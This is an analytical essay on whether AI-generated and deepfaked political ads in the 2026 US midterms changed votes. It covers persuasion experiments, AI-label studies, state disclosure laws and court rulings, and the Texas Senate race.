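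Advertising rarely decides elections, and one reason is that the two sides' ads largely cancel out. In the average county with a governor's race, Sides and colleagues counted about 1,779 Democratic airings and 1,788 Republican ones over the last two months. They estimated that each side's ads were worth about one point, so the net effect was almost nothing, but a side that stopped advertising would have lost that point. Cancellation can't explain a lack of effect in experiments that randomise individual voters, because the opposing campaign doesn't know who is in the treatment group and can't aim its replies at them.

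The same could have happened in 2026. Republicans bought most of the AI-generated ads, but Democrats were also running ads, mostly without known AI content. The Republican ads could have persuaded people at the usual rate without visibly affecting the results.

### Primaries and lesser-known candidates

In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't rely on the party label. Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in primaries and in ballot measures, which also lack party labels. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, their partner's home visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 points a week later, nearly three times the average for the other primary experiments.

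Ads also have a larger effect when voters know little about the candidates. In the border-county estimates, the same advantage in airings has about twice the effect in a Senate race that it has in a presidential one, and almost 20 times the effect in a race for state treasurer. Sides and colleagues found that ads for one office had little effect on other races on the same ballot. This suggests that the ads changed people's minds about a candidate. If they had mainly brought one party's supporters to the polls, that party's other candidates would have gained too.

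Coppock and colleagues found no clear difference in effect between primary and general election ads, but their study was a weak test of this idea. The ads were about presidential candidates, several of them already very famous, and even during the primaries the study asked people how they would vote in the general election.

The 2026 midterms had no presidential race, which should have made ads somewhat more effective than in 2024. The deepfakes in the Kentucky primary between Thomas Massie and Ed Gallrein probably had more potential to influence voters than similar ads in the general election, although Massie was already well known.

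New information can sometimes change votes in a general election too. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, Rogers and Nickerson worked with an abortion-rights group that identified voters who shared its views, many of whom wrongly thought the Republican senator did as well. Kalla and Broockman report that mailers correcting the mistake changed the vote by 3.9 points. They consider the conditions very unusual, because the group had to survey voters individually and the senator's position was unpopular in the state.

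Perhaps the best reason to think deepfakes could be more effective than ordinary ads is that they let a campaign invent a damaging claim, when it would normally have to find a damaging fact that voters haven't heard. This works only if viewers believe the claim and the target can't correct it in time.

### From a small effect to votes in a close race

Suppose three million people vote in a two-candidate Senate race, and a campaign's ad reaches 60% of them, or 1.8 million. Suppose also that the ad has the same effect as Kalla and Broockman's best guess for campaign contact, so that one viewer in 800 votes for the sponsor instead of the opponent. Finally, suppose turnout stays the same and the opponent doesn't buy more ads in response.

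The ad then gets 2,250 voters to switch candidates, which changes the gap between the candidates by 4,500 votes, or 0.15% of the total vote. At the optimistic rate of one in 175, about 10,300 people switch and the gap changes by about 20,600 votes, or 0.7%. Either change could decide a very close Senate race but wouldn't matter in a typical one.

Elections are sometimes close enough for ads to change the result. Gordon and Hartmann (2013) estimated that three states would have voted for the other party's candidate in the 2000 presidential election if there had been no advertising.

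The cost figures lead to a similar conclusion. In the September count, spending averaged about $510,000 per Republican AI-generated ad. At the estimated $200 per vote for Senate races, that would win about 2,550 votes if the ad is as effective as an ordinary one. It would probably win fewer at 2026 ad prices, especially for outside groups.

Almost no experiment could detect an effect of one voter in 800, or 0.125 percentage points. A simple two-group experiment would need about 2.5 million people in each group, more in total than the imaginary state has voters. Asking people about the candidates beforehand could cut that to around 630,000 per group. Even the Acronym experiment, with two million participants and a standard error of 0.12 points, could only detect effects on average turnout of about a third of a point or more. Sides and colleagues could measure effects as small as one voter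 in 800 because they pooled 18 years of elections, whereas AI-generated ads have had only one election with heavy spending.

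## Experiments with AI-made and deepfaked political ads

Randomised experiments are the most direct evidence on whether AI-generated ads persuade people, but researchers have published few of them, and most are small. The results are most consistent with AI-generated ads working about as well as similar ads made without AI. None shows that AI-generated ads have no effect, and none tested an ad from the 2026 midterms.

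The news reports saying that AI ads didn't sway voters may therefore rest on other kinds of evidence. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) cites Republican strategists who said after heavy losses that campaigns were still learning to use AI in ads and had much left to try. CNA's summary also mentions experts but no experiment.

### AI-generated ads compared with no political ad

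Few public tests have compared an AI-generated ad with no political ad. Grow Progress' *Can AI Voices Persuade Voters?* describes two that apparently date from August 2023. Synthetic voices have improved a lot since then. Grow Progress sells ad testing to campaigns, so it benefits from results that make testing look necessary.

The company Trilogy Interactive made two video ads meant to help the Democrats, one about drug prices and one about abortion. It recorded each with four narrators: a woman, a man, a female AI voice and a male AI voice. Grow Progress randomly assigned American adults to watch one of the versions or an unrelated placebo ad, then asked about their vote. The table shows the change in support for the Democrats, in points, compared with the placebo group.

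| Narrator | Drug-price ad | Abortion ad | Abortion ad, men only | Abortion ad, women only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human woman | +9 | −3 | −5 | +1 |
| Human man | +7 | +4 | −6 | +15 |
| Female AI voice | +1 | 0 | −11 | +11 |
| Male AI voice | +9 | −2 | −14 | +10 |

The drug-price ad with the male AI voice appeared to gain 9 points, about four times the average for ordinary ads in the most favourable year of the Swayable tests. That gain is too large to take literally. All four versions were compared with the same placebo group, so if that group happened to contain unusually few Democrats, every version would look effective.

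Grow Progress gave no sample sizes or margins of error, but its comments on the abortion ad allow a rough estimate. Among men, it described the drops of 11 and 14 points as statistically significant but did not say this about the drops of 5 and 6. If the smaller drops were not significant, the margin of error among men was between 6 and 11 points. For the whole sample, which is about twice as large, it would be roughly 4 to 8 points. Most of the differences in the table could therefore be due to chance.

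The human voices did better than the AI voices on average, by 3 points for the drug-price ad and 1.5 points for the abortion ad. But the two AI voices differed from each other by 8 points for the drug-price ad. If any of these differences are real, the particular voice probably mattered more than whether it was synthetic.

Men may have been reacting to the ad's attack on Republicans over abortion rather than to its use of AI, since they also moved away from the Democrats after hearing the human narrators. A significant drop for one version and a non-significant drop for another don't establish that the two versions differ. The gap between the male AI voice and the human man was 8 points, which could easily be chance with a margin of error of 6 to 11 points.

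### AI-generated ads compared with human-made ones

For a campaign choosing between a film crew and an AI tool, the difference in persuasive effect between the two versions of an ad matters, but it is much harder to measure than the effect of either version. Suppose an ordinary ad moves support by 1 point, and making it with AI adds or removes a quarter of that effect. A simple two-group experiment would need around 630,000 people per version to reliably detect the 0.25-point difference. The published tests used hundreds or thousands of participants, so a finding of "no significant difference" is likely whether or not AI has some influence on persuasion.

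In a Utah Valley University study, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) asked 632 people how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure about federal housing assistance. Each participant then watched one of four videos, in which either a real or an AI-generated speaker argued for or against the measure. Students had made the AI versions with publicly available tools. Participants answered the questions about the measure again before the researchers told them that the video might be fake.

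The researchers found no significant difference in opinion change between the real and the AI-generated videos. They used "deepfake" for any video that AI created or altered, and concluded that deepfakes had influenced potential voters "just as effectively as real media". The videos concerned a policy, so the test provides little evidence about deepfakes that show an opponent saying invented words.

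Even for policy videos, that conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The experiment had no group that watched nothing, so it can't show that either kind of video persuaded anyone. The problem is worse because the researchers measured opinion change as the absolute difference between each person's first and second answers, which discards the direction of the change.

Suppose ten people watch a video in favour of the measure, and five move one step towards voting yes while five move one step towards voting no. The video has gained nothing on balance, but the average absolute change is one full step, the same as if all ten had moved towards yes. People also answer a little differently when asked the same question twice, and taking absolute values counts that noise as opinion change, so a video on an unrelated topic might have produced a similar score.

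The sample was also small. With about 316 people for each kind of video, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, which would be about 11 percentage points for a yes-or-no vote near 50%. An AI-generated video could have been substantially worse or better than the real one without the researchers noticing.

After being told that the video might be fake, only 16.4% of participants who had watched an AI-generated video identified it as a deepfake, while 58.7% thought it was real. Among all participants, whether their video was real or AI-generated, 19.3% called it a deepfake. If the two groups were equally large, about 22% of those who had watched a real video must have called it a deepfake. Viewers therefore suspected the real videos slightly more often than the AI-generated ones, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

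This makes it more plausible that the two kinds of video have similar effects, despite the weak measurement. Viewers who can't tell a synthetic speaker from a real one have little reason to react differently to the same argument, unless the synthetic speaker is subtly less engaging.

#### Tests by a political funder and an ad-testing company

Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) describes an experiment with more realistic production. Higher Ground Labs funds technology for progressive campaigns, so it had an interest in finding that AI was useful. In August 2024 it had several agencies make short video and image ads with varying amounts of AI. It told campaigns that experimenting with AI was safe because it found no backlash, although that is only a null result.

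AI-generated ads that a person reviewed at the end were the most persuasive, followed by mostly AI-made ads with some human editing, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Fear Not Humans, AI Is Not Here for Your Campaign Job*. But the teams also worked differently. An executive whose company's platform hosted the ads described one approach as two hours of content creation plus pre-testing, in contrast to those that used no AI or mixed it with human editing.

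A team that makes many ads, tests them and keeps the best should end up with better ads than a team that skips the test. Human-made ads might have done just as well after the same selection, so the result isn't good evidence that AI footage or AI writing is more persuasive in itself. A campaign may not care why the ads work, since AI makes it cheap to produce enough versions to choose from.

The study of consumer preferences that Greenwood covered in September points in the opposite direction. The market research company Ipsos had published it in May as *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* (2026). Researchers from Ipsos and Syracuse University showed 3,000 American consumers ten human-made ads for major brands and ten AI-generated counterparts. The human-made ads scored 14% higher on an index of short-term sales impact and 17% higher on an index of long-term brand strength.

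Greenwood reported that the AI ads were 14% and 17% weaker, but those figures are how much stronger the human-made ads were. The AI ads were about 12% and 15% weaker. More importantly, neither index measures votes. Ipsos predicts sales from survey responses, and a product commercial, unlike a political ad, has no opposing candidate whose support it could reduce.

The two sets of ads also differed in much more than the tool that made the pictures. Google's Gemini inferred a creative brief from each original ad, then turned the brief into a new concept and a shot list. OpenAI's Sora 2 generated the footage, which nobody edited. Professional teams produced the human-made ads for brands such as Cheerios and Fiat. The experiment therefore compared professional advertising with an almost fully automated process, rather than two versions of one script. Political consultants who use AI can still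 write the script and edit the footage themselves.

Ten pairs is also a small sample, given how much ads vary. Both Cheerios ads scored near the top of Ipsos's database, while the AI-generated Fiat ad was among the least emotionally stirring in the set. Replacing a few brands could noticeably change the averages. The AI-generated ads did best when they presented a simple problem and solution, and worst when they told a story. Many attack ads are also simple and direct, so AI's disadvantage might be smaller in politics, but this is a guess.

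Ipsos sells the tool it used to test the ads, so it benefits from finding that AI ads look fine but underperform, which gives advertisers a reason to pay for testing. That doesn't make its results wrong, but research summarised by NYU Stern found that ads with visuals created by generative AI outperformed both human-made ads and human-made ads modified by AI. The evidence from commercial advertising is therefore mixed, and findings about customers may not apply to voters.

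### Deepfakes compared with the same false claim in other formats

A deepfake combines a false claim with footage that seems to prove it. If a deepfake hurts a candidate, the same claim might have done as much damage in a headline or an invented quotation. To measure what the video adds, researchers have to present the same claim in different formats.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested deepfakes they had made with industry partners and a professional actor. Their sample of 5,750 Americans was nationally representative, according to PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters — But Not More Than Headlines or Audio*. The researchers randomly varied whether participants got fabricated videos of public officials, authentic videos, or comparable misinformation as text headlines or audio. Participants then rated how credible the material was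 and how they felt about the person in it.

Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reported that deepfake videos convinced over 40% of participants that a scandal had occurred when it hadn't. That share is alarming, but text and audio were about equally convincing, so the video format added almost nothing to the deception.

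If about 1,400 people saw each format and 40% of them believed the story, the 95% interval for the difference between two formats would extend about 3.6 percentage points in each direction. The experiment would then rule out a large advantage for video, but not one of 2 or 3 points. If video led 2 or 3 more people in every 100 to believe a story, far fewer than that would probably change their vote.

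The deepfakes made people feel more negative about their targets, about as much as other fake news and negative campaign ads did. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that deepfakes work like other attacks. It is also evidence against the claim that deepfakes don't work at all, assuming that negative ads work.

The study's main weakness is its age. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, but Nieman Lab covered an early version soon after the 2020 election, when convincing deepfakes were still fairly hard to make. Someone who noticed an odd mouth movement in one of those videos might well believe a current one. The gap between video and text could therefore be larger now.

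There are two reasons to doubt that it has grown very much. First, participants believed text and audio about as often as video, even though a headline has no footage, so many people seem to judge such stories by whether the claim sounds plausible. Better footage would mainly persuade those who find the claim plausible but noticed flaws in the video. Second, the Utah experiment used recent tools, and its viewers were no better than chance at spotting AI, yet the AI-generated videos showed no sign of a special advantage, although the test was too crude to rule one out.

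*The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (July 2026) reported that more recent video also had less effect than the researchers had expected. Their experiment was preregistered, meaning that they recorded their plan before collecting the data. They presented a scenario as an AI-generated video, as long text with AI-generated images, as long text alone or as a short text. The scenarios concerned international relations and weren't attacks on a politician, so this is only indirect evidence about deepfakes in campaigns.

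Earlier experiments found even less deception, but their videos are now mainly of historical interest. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* described one that used BuzzFeed's fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Two groups saw edited versions that hid that the video was fake, and another saw the full version, which explains how deepfakes work. The edited versions were no more likely than the full one to convince people that Obama had used the insult, though they left many more viewers unsure. The words were very out of character for Obama, unlike the monologue in Ken Paxton's video of James Talarico.

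A deepfake can have a larger effect on a race than an equally credible false headline if it reaches more people. A video can be used in a television commercial, and people may share it because it is funny or shocking. If a deepfake reaches ten times as many voters as a written lie and convinces the same proportion, it deceives ten times as many. Experiments that assign each participant to a format don't measure this difference in reach.

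### Effects on the target and on the sponsor

An attack ad can hurt its target and also cause backlash against its sponsor, but most of the research covers only part of this. Barari and colleagues measured feelings about the target. The Utah experiment had no candidates. Grow Progress asked about voting for the Democrats, the party its ads favoured, so its figures include any backlash. However, those ads used AI only for the narrator's voice. A good test would show people a deepfake and its sponsor's name, then ask which candidate they would vote for.

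The evidence that deepfakes harm the candidates they target is mixed. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) summarised earlier research as showing that deepfakes are more likely to weaken trust in elections and the media than to change how people rate any one candidate. This is compatible with Barari and colleagues' finding if deepfakes, like ordinary negative ads, usually do a candidate little damage.

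Viewers can punish a sponsor for using AI only if they know about it. In the Utah test, only about one in six viewers of an AI-generated video recognised it as AI, even after a warning. In the Ipsos study, a quarter of those who saw an AI-generated ad were at least somewhat confident that it was AI. Suppose 16% of an ad's viewers recognise the fake and one in twenty of them stops supporting the sponsor. The sponsor would lose 0.8% of viewers, which would cancel most of a typical ad's gain of about one percentage point. But one in twenty is a high rate for a single ad. If only one in a hundred left, the loss would be 0.16%, too small for almost any experiment to detect.

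Backlash is probably more likely when viewers are told that an ad used AI. Experiments that add disclaimers, such as the New York University one reported in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), measure the effect of the disclaimer as well as the ad, so they don't show that unlabelled AI ads backfire. Most of the AI-generated ads that researchers found in 2026 had no disclaimer.

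Some of the 2026 ads, such as the one with the singing Talarico, were so obviously fake that viewers could tell without a notice. The experiments used mostly realistic videos, so it is unclear whether viewers of obvious fakes resent the sponsor or enjoy the joke. Their reaction presumably depends on whom they already support.

### What a viewing in a survey leaves out

People in these experiments watched the ad because the researchers asked them to. The Utah team tried to imitate scrolling through social media, and Ipsos a distracting environment, but neither could reproduce a whole campaign, in which voters see hundreds of other messages. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* describes any extra content, AI-generated or not, as a tiny addition to what voters already see. It expects a stronger effect where few messages circulate, so a deepfake would have more effect in a local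 race than in a Senate race.

A similar difference may exist for chatbots. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which prolonged covert persuasion had very little effect.

The targets of real deepfakes also respond, as Talarico did, so a survey that ends before any reply may overstate the damage. But news coverage of the dispute can bring the false claim to people who would never have seen the ad, and a survey doesn't measure the effect on them.

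Using fictional political scenarios probably inflates the measured effects too. The Utah researchers invented a ballot measure on housing, a subject they chose because it was unlikely to arouse strong feelings. Participants had no party position to follow and had never heard arguments about the measure, so a video that swayed them might have no effect in a Senate race.

Other features of the experiments could lead to underestimates of the risk. Students and researchers made several of the videos, whereas a campaign can test dozens of ads and spend its money on the best one. A campaign can also show an ad repeatedly to the voters most likely to believe it. Researchers have an ethical duty to tell participants that a deepfake was fake, usually in the same session, so the experiments don't measure how long an uncorrected deepfake's effects last or whether the false memory later affects people's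 votes.

A campaign could avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning areas to receive an AI-generated ad, a human-made version or neither, then comparing the election returns. The AI-generated ad wouldn't need to be a deepfake, and one with an openly synthetic background would raise few ethical objections. Researchers have run area-level experiments with ordinary Facebook and Instagram ads, but no campaign seems to have published one on the AI-generated ads of 2026.

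## What AI labels do to a candidate, and the laws that require them

Telling viewers that an ad used AI seems to lower their opinion of the candidate who ran it, at least a little. The main evidence is a 2024 experiment at New York University, which its leader, Scott Brennen, described to Marketplace. Participants watched two ads for invented candidates in county commission races in real districts. The ads carried Michigan's required label, Florida's required label or no label, and the candidates were Republicans, Democrats or of no clear party. Participants rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the ads' accuracy.

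Michigan's label says the video was "manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct "that did not occur". Florida's says only that the video was made wholly or partly with generative AI. Neither label tells viewers both that the ad used AI and that the scene never happened. Brennen found clear differences in how people responded to the two labels. Participants who saw Michigan's tended to assume the video had been edited by ordinary means, as did those who saw no label.

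The labels lowered participants' ratings of candidates from their own party and of candidates with no party. Ratings of the other party's candidates didn't clearly fall, probably because they were already low. In a general election, most people who think slightly less of their own party's candidate will vote for that candidate anyway. Brennen thought the labels might matter more for fundraising and turnout.

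Participants rated the attacker and the target about equally when an attack ad had no label. Adding a label lowered the attacker's ratings but did not change those of the target, whom lawmakers presumably wanted to protect. The researchers had not expected these results.

Brennen called the label effects "pretty small", partly because many viewers didn't notice the labels. If only half the viewers noticed them, the effect on those people was about twice the average. The sample was also modest, at about 1,000 people according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. If a third saw each version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.2 standard deviations in the ratings of a single ad, so the unexpected result for attack ads is worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

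### Newer label experiments

A foundation run by the trade association for American political consultants has since tested labels on more realistic ads, as Campaigns & Elections describes in *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The foundation used the same script for two versions of an ad for a mayoral candidate. One contained no AI, and in the other, AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different people saw each version with and without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

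Approval of the message fell sharply when the AI label appeared. The label made viewers more distrustful even if the ad contained no AI, so at least part of the penalty comes from the label itself. Labels in large type reduced trust, while many viewers missed those in small type. Consultants have an interest in looser label rules, and the magazine's account doesn't give a sample size. The drop in approval might also fade by election day, or even before the ad ends.

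Viewers can distrust a message and still find it persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated text about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the text was. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human-expert label. Each group had only roughly 530 people, so the study could have missed a modest loss of persuasion.

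Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found a similar pattern in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a study of 3,861 people. An AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. TV Technology reported that the research company MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video ads and found that none hurt an ad's performance.

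These results don't necessarily conflict with the New York University study, because policy texts and commercials have no candidate who can look dishonest. A label may damage the reputation of a politician who used AI while leaving the ad's argument about as persuasive as before. None of these experiments shows how many votes the politician would lose as a result.

### Why sponsors have reason to avoid labels

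Even a small penalty from voters for labeled ads gives campaigns a reason not to label them. Suppose an AI-generated ad gains its sponsor 1 point among the people who watch it, and a label would reduce that gain by 0.3 points. A candidate who labels the ad gains 0.7 points, while a rival who runs a similar ad without a label gains the full point. A journalist or regulator might notice the missing label, but that risk would change the rival's decision only if it outweighed the 0.3 points. A small fine would hardly matter to a sponsor spending $510,000 to show an ad, which was the Republican average in September.

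The incentive to leave off a label is strongest for the most deceptive ads, because a fake confession loses most of its force if viewers know it is fake, while a synthetic wheat field works almost as well. If campaigns follow their interests, the labels will end up mainly on ads that hardly need them. Labels also hurt cautious campaigns, since the consultants' experiment found that labeling an ad reduces trust even when it contains almost no AI.

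In a survey reported by FiftyPlusOne, only 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic ones said it would be ethical to make an ad entirely with AI and not disclose it. With disclosure, the shares rose to 68% and 56%. These views may be consistent with the shortage of disclaimers in 2026, because many of the ads used AI for only a few shots, and consultants may judge that differently.

Labelling only some ads could also make the others more believable. Viewers who learn to expect a notice on fake footage may assume that footage without one is real. Researchers who study fact-checking call a similar reaction the implied truth effect.

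To test whether a label on one ad makes viewers trust a later unlabelled deepfake more, researchers could show one group a labelled ad and then an unlabelled deepfake, show another group the same two ads with no labels, and compare how much each group trusts the deepfake. Neither Brennen nor the consultants' foundation has described making that comparison. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem, the consequences of mislabelling AI-generated images, in *That’s another doom I haven’t thought about*. For political video ads, the effect is plausible but seems to be untested.

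### Federal and state rules in November 2026

No federal law required political ads to disclose their use of AI. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, considered writing a rule but voted against it in September 2024 (FEC, *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Instead it issued guidance on how its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies to AI. Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard called the ban "technology neutral" in their *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. But the ban mainly concerns people who pretend to speak or raise money for someone else's campaign, so an attack ad that names its real sponsor may be legal even if it contains a deepfake.

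In October 2026, Representative Shontel Brown proposed a federal label for simulated or altered video and audio of candidates, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. That month, the Federal Communications Commission was considering a request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, ABC News reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

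States had done much more. By June 2026, over 30 had laws on AI-generated media that applied to political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein. The most common requirement is a label. Maryland and Texas prohibit realistic impersonations intended to deceive voters, and some other states let people sue over the use of their face or voice. In most states the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue its sponsor, but in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

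The laws also differ in which ads they cover. Florida's label applies to all uses of generative AI, according to Brennen, and Michigan's only to deceptive ones. Hawaii's law, Act 191, covered an ad only if it showed someone saying or doing something they hadn't and would lead a reasonable viewer to believe it. It probably would not have covered the fake James Talarico who sings a parody of a show tune, and it certainly would not have covered a synthetic background. An ad without a disclaimer could therefore be legal even in a state that required labels. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported in September that state laws had not stopped AI ads from running without disclosure. Narrow definitions may be one reason.

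Timing is probably another factor. Most of the laws apply only during the last 30 to 120 days before an election. For the November 3 election, a 120-day window opened on July 6 and a 30-day window on October 4. The Wesleyan Media Project had listed 164 of its eventual 289 ads a month before the 30-day window opened. Hawaii's law covered an unusually long period, from early February of each election year until the general election.

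### Free-speech rulings against the state laws

Courts have ruled mostly on whether states may have such laws, and much less on which ads break them.

| State | Latest ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California | August 2025: the law is unconstitutional | The state can't enforce it against the three plaintiffs |
| Hawaii | January 2026: the law is unconstitutional | The plaintiffs won, three days before the law's 2026 period began |
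| Minnesota | February 2026: no injunction | The ban stays in force during the lawsuit |
| Montana | September 2026: the law is probably unconstitutional | The state can't enforce it against one political committee and its ad coordinator |

Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, brought the California case. The satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined him. The law they challenged, AB 2839, covered altered media that looked authentic and was likely to harm a candidate. It allowed satire only with a label.

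In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law that restricts speech. It requires the state to have a compelling reason and to use the least restrictive means available. The judge accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling reason, but found that California had not shown that less restrictive methods would fail. The state could have relied on defamation law and fact-checking, for example, or restricted only false statements about matters such as when and where to vote.

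The judge also objected to the label because text of the required size would have filled the screen in many videos, and a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size rule, but the judge found that the remaining requirement would single out satire for labels while leaving more harmful deepfakes unlabeled.

The judge also objected that nobody can reliably say which fakes are "likely to harm" a candidate. An AI-generated video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others. When the judge asked whether the law covered the Harris parody, the state's lawyer took no position. The standard is vague partly because an ad's effect is hard to predict, even for researchers, and a speaker who guesses wrong could end up in court.

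California appealed, and in March 2026 Weaver urged the appeals court to uphold the decision (*Brief of Professor Russell L. Weaver as Amicus Curiae*, 2026). By August, California lawmakers were trying again to regulate AI campaign content, according to The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026).

Hawaii's law failed for similar reasons. Its disclaimer had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any other text. According to the US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the state's expert described deepfakes as realistic and memorable, and said they spread too fast for corrections to keep up. The plaintiffs' expert answered that the same is true of written misinformation. Barari and colleagues similarly found in an experiment that deepfakes were no more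 convincing than text. The judge concluded that targeted replies and voter education looked like workable alternatives to restricting speech.

California's law had an exemption for satire, but it was struck down anyway, and the judge's objections went well beyond satire. Wiley Rein's guide therefore oversimplifies when it says that the California and Hawaii laws were struck down because they had no such exemption. A state that only added an exemption for satire might still lose in court.

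Montana's law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). A federal court blocked the law less than seven weeks before the election, allowing the committee Accountability in State Government to run the ads it had planned for state legislative races (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). The committee's fear of prosecution was realistic because the state's election regulator had already acted on complaints during the primary.

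Courts have twice declined to block Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes, both times for procedural reasons, without settling whether it is constitutional. An appeals court refused to suspend the ban because the state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). X, the social media company, had failed earlier because it hadn't shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025).

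### Platform rules

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have their own disclosure rules for political ads, according to Wiley Rein's guide. Instagram also automatically labels images made or altered with certain AI tools. These rules don't apply to broadcast television, and states have limited power to impose stricter ones. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) threw out a second California law, which placed duties on platforms. The ruling was based on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, rather than on free speech.

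Ordinary posts by candidates seem to carry almost no AI labels. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* examined 505 images from candidates' posts on X between 2023 and 2025, all of which an AI detector had flagged. None had a disclosure from either the candidate or the platform.

Some of the 505 flagged images were probably not AI-generated. In a test on 340 images, the detector wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 genuine ones, or roughly one in ten. It flagged only 6% of the candidates' images, so mistakes could make up much of the 505. But even if only 100 of them used AI, none of those 100 had a label.

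### Whether labels weakened the 2026 ads

Too few AI-generated ads carried labels for labelling to explain weak persuasion in 2026. In the September count, ads with a disclaimer accounted for about 22% of the spending. Suppose unlabelled ads moved viewers 1 point toward their sponsors and labelled ads had no effect. The average effect, weighted by spending, would still be 0.78 points, which almost no experiment could distinguish from 1 point. The average would fall to zero only if each labelled ad moved viewers about 3.5 points against its sponsor, and the label experiments provide no evidence of a backlash that large.

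*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* offers little evidence that the laws had an indirect effect by discouraging campaigns from making the most deceptive ads. It compared candidates' websites, emails and posts on X before and after their states adopted such laws, and found no clear overall difference in how much AI-generated content they produced. Candidates for federal office used slightly less where a law applied, though the researchers warn that the law may not be the cause. The data end in 2025, before the large increase in spending on AI-generated ads.

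## What the results of races with many AI ads can show

James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms according to a photo caption in Javaid's article for NPR, won the Texas Senate race by 12 percentage points. Candidates supported by well-known AI videos lost in Los Angeles and North Carolina, but some primary winners also had AI-generated ads on their side. These results can't show whether the ads worked, because nobody knows how many votes any of these candidates would have received without them.

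### Texas

At least four sponsors published AI-generated images of Talarico. In *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, Tuquero (2026) traced three of them. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee showed a synthetic Talarico reading aloud posts the real Talarico had written on X. In June, a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, posted six ads over several days, including the *Sound of Music* parody. The same month, Greg Abbott, the state's Republican governor, posted a picture of what seemed to be a female Talarico. The fourth sponsor, Talarico's opponent Ken Paxton, released his video of Talarico rewriting the Bible around the start of September.

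Paxton's video stitched together real remarks by Talarico about God, Christianity and biological sex, but changed some of the wording and dropped some of the context, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). A viewer who turned against Talarico after watching it may therefore have been reacting to his actual views. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to use the quotes without the fake footage, which tied him to a technology that voters distrust.

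The effect of one of the Citizens for Sanity ads is even harder to separate from that of ordinary campaigning. Talarico had once said that the southern border should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door." The ad showed him rolling out the mat for a group of armed, tattooed men and left out the lock. Tuquero pointed out that Paxton and other critics had often cut the quotation in the same place without AI. If a Texan believed in November that Talarico wanted an open border, no one could tell whether the ad or the critics' shortened quotation was responsible.

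The Citizens for Sanity campaign was small for Texas. The group paid a six-figure sum for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). By June 22 its ads had appeared on Facebook about 1.4 million times, or once for every 14 registered voters in the state. By comparison, the Acronym experiment in 2020 delivered 754 impressions per person and barely changed turnout. Some of the Citizens for Sanity ads also spread on X, but many of the people who saw them there must have lived outside Texas.

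Sponsors spent far more than this on other advertising. They spent over $112 million on the race between September 8 and 27, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). The project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports another $96 million in the next two weeks and $89 million in the two weeks after that. A $1 million campaign would be about a third of one percent of that seven-week total. At the $200 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimated for Senate races, it would win about 5,000 votes, far fewer than Talarico's winning margin of nearly 1.2 million.

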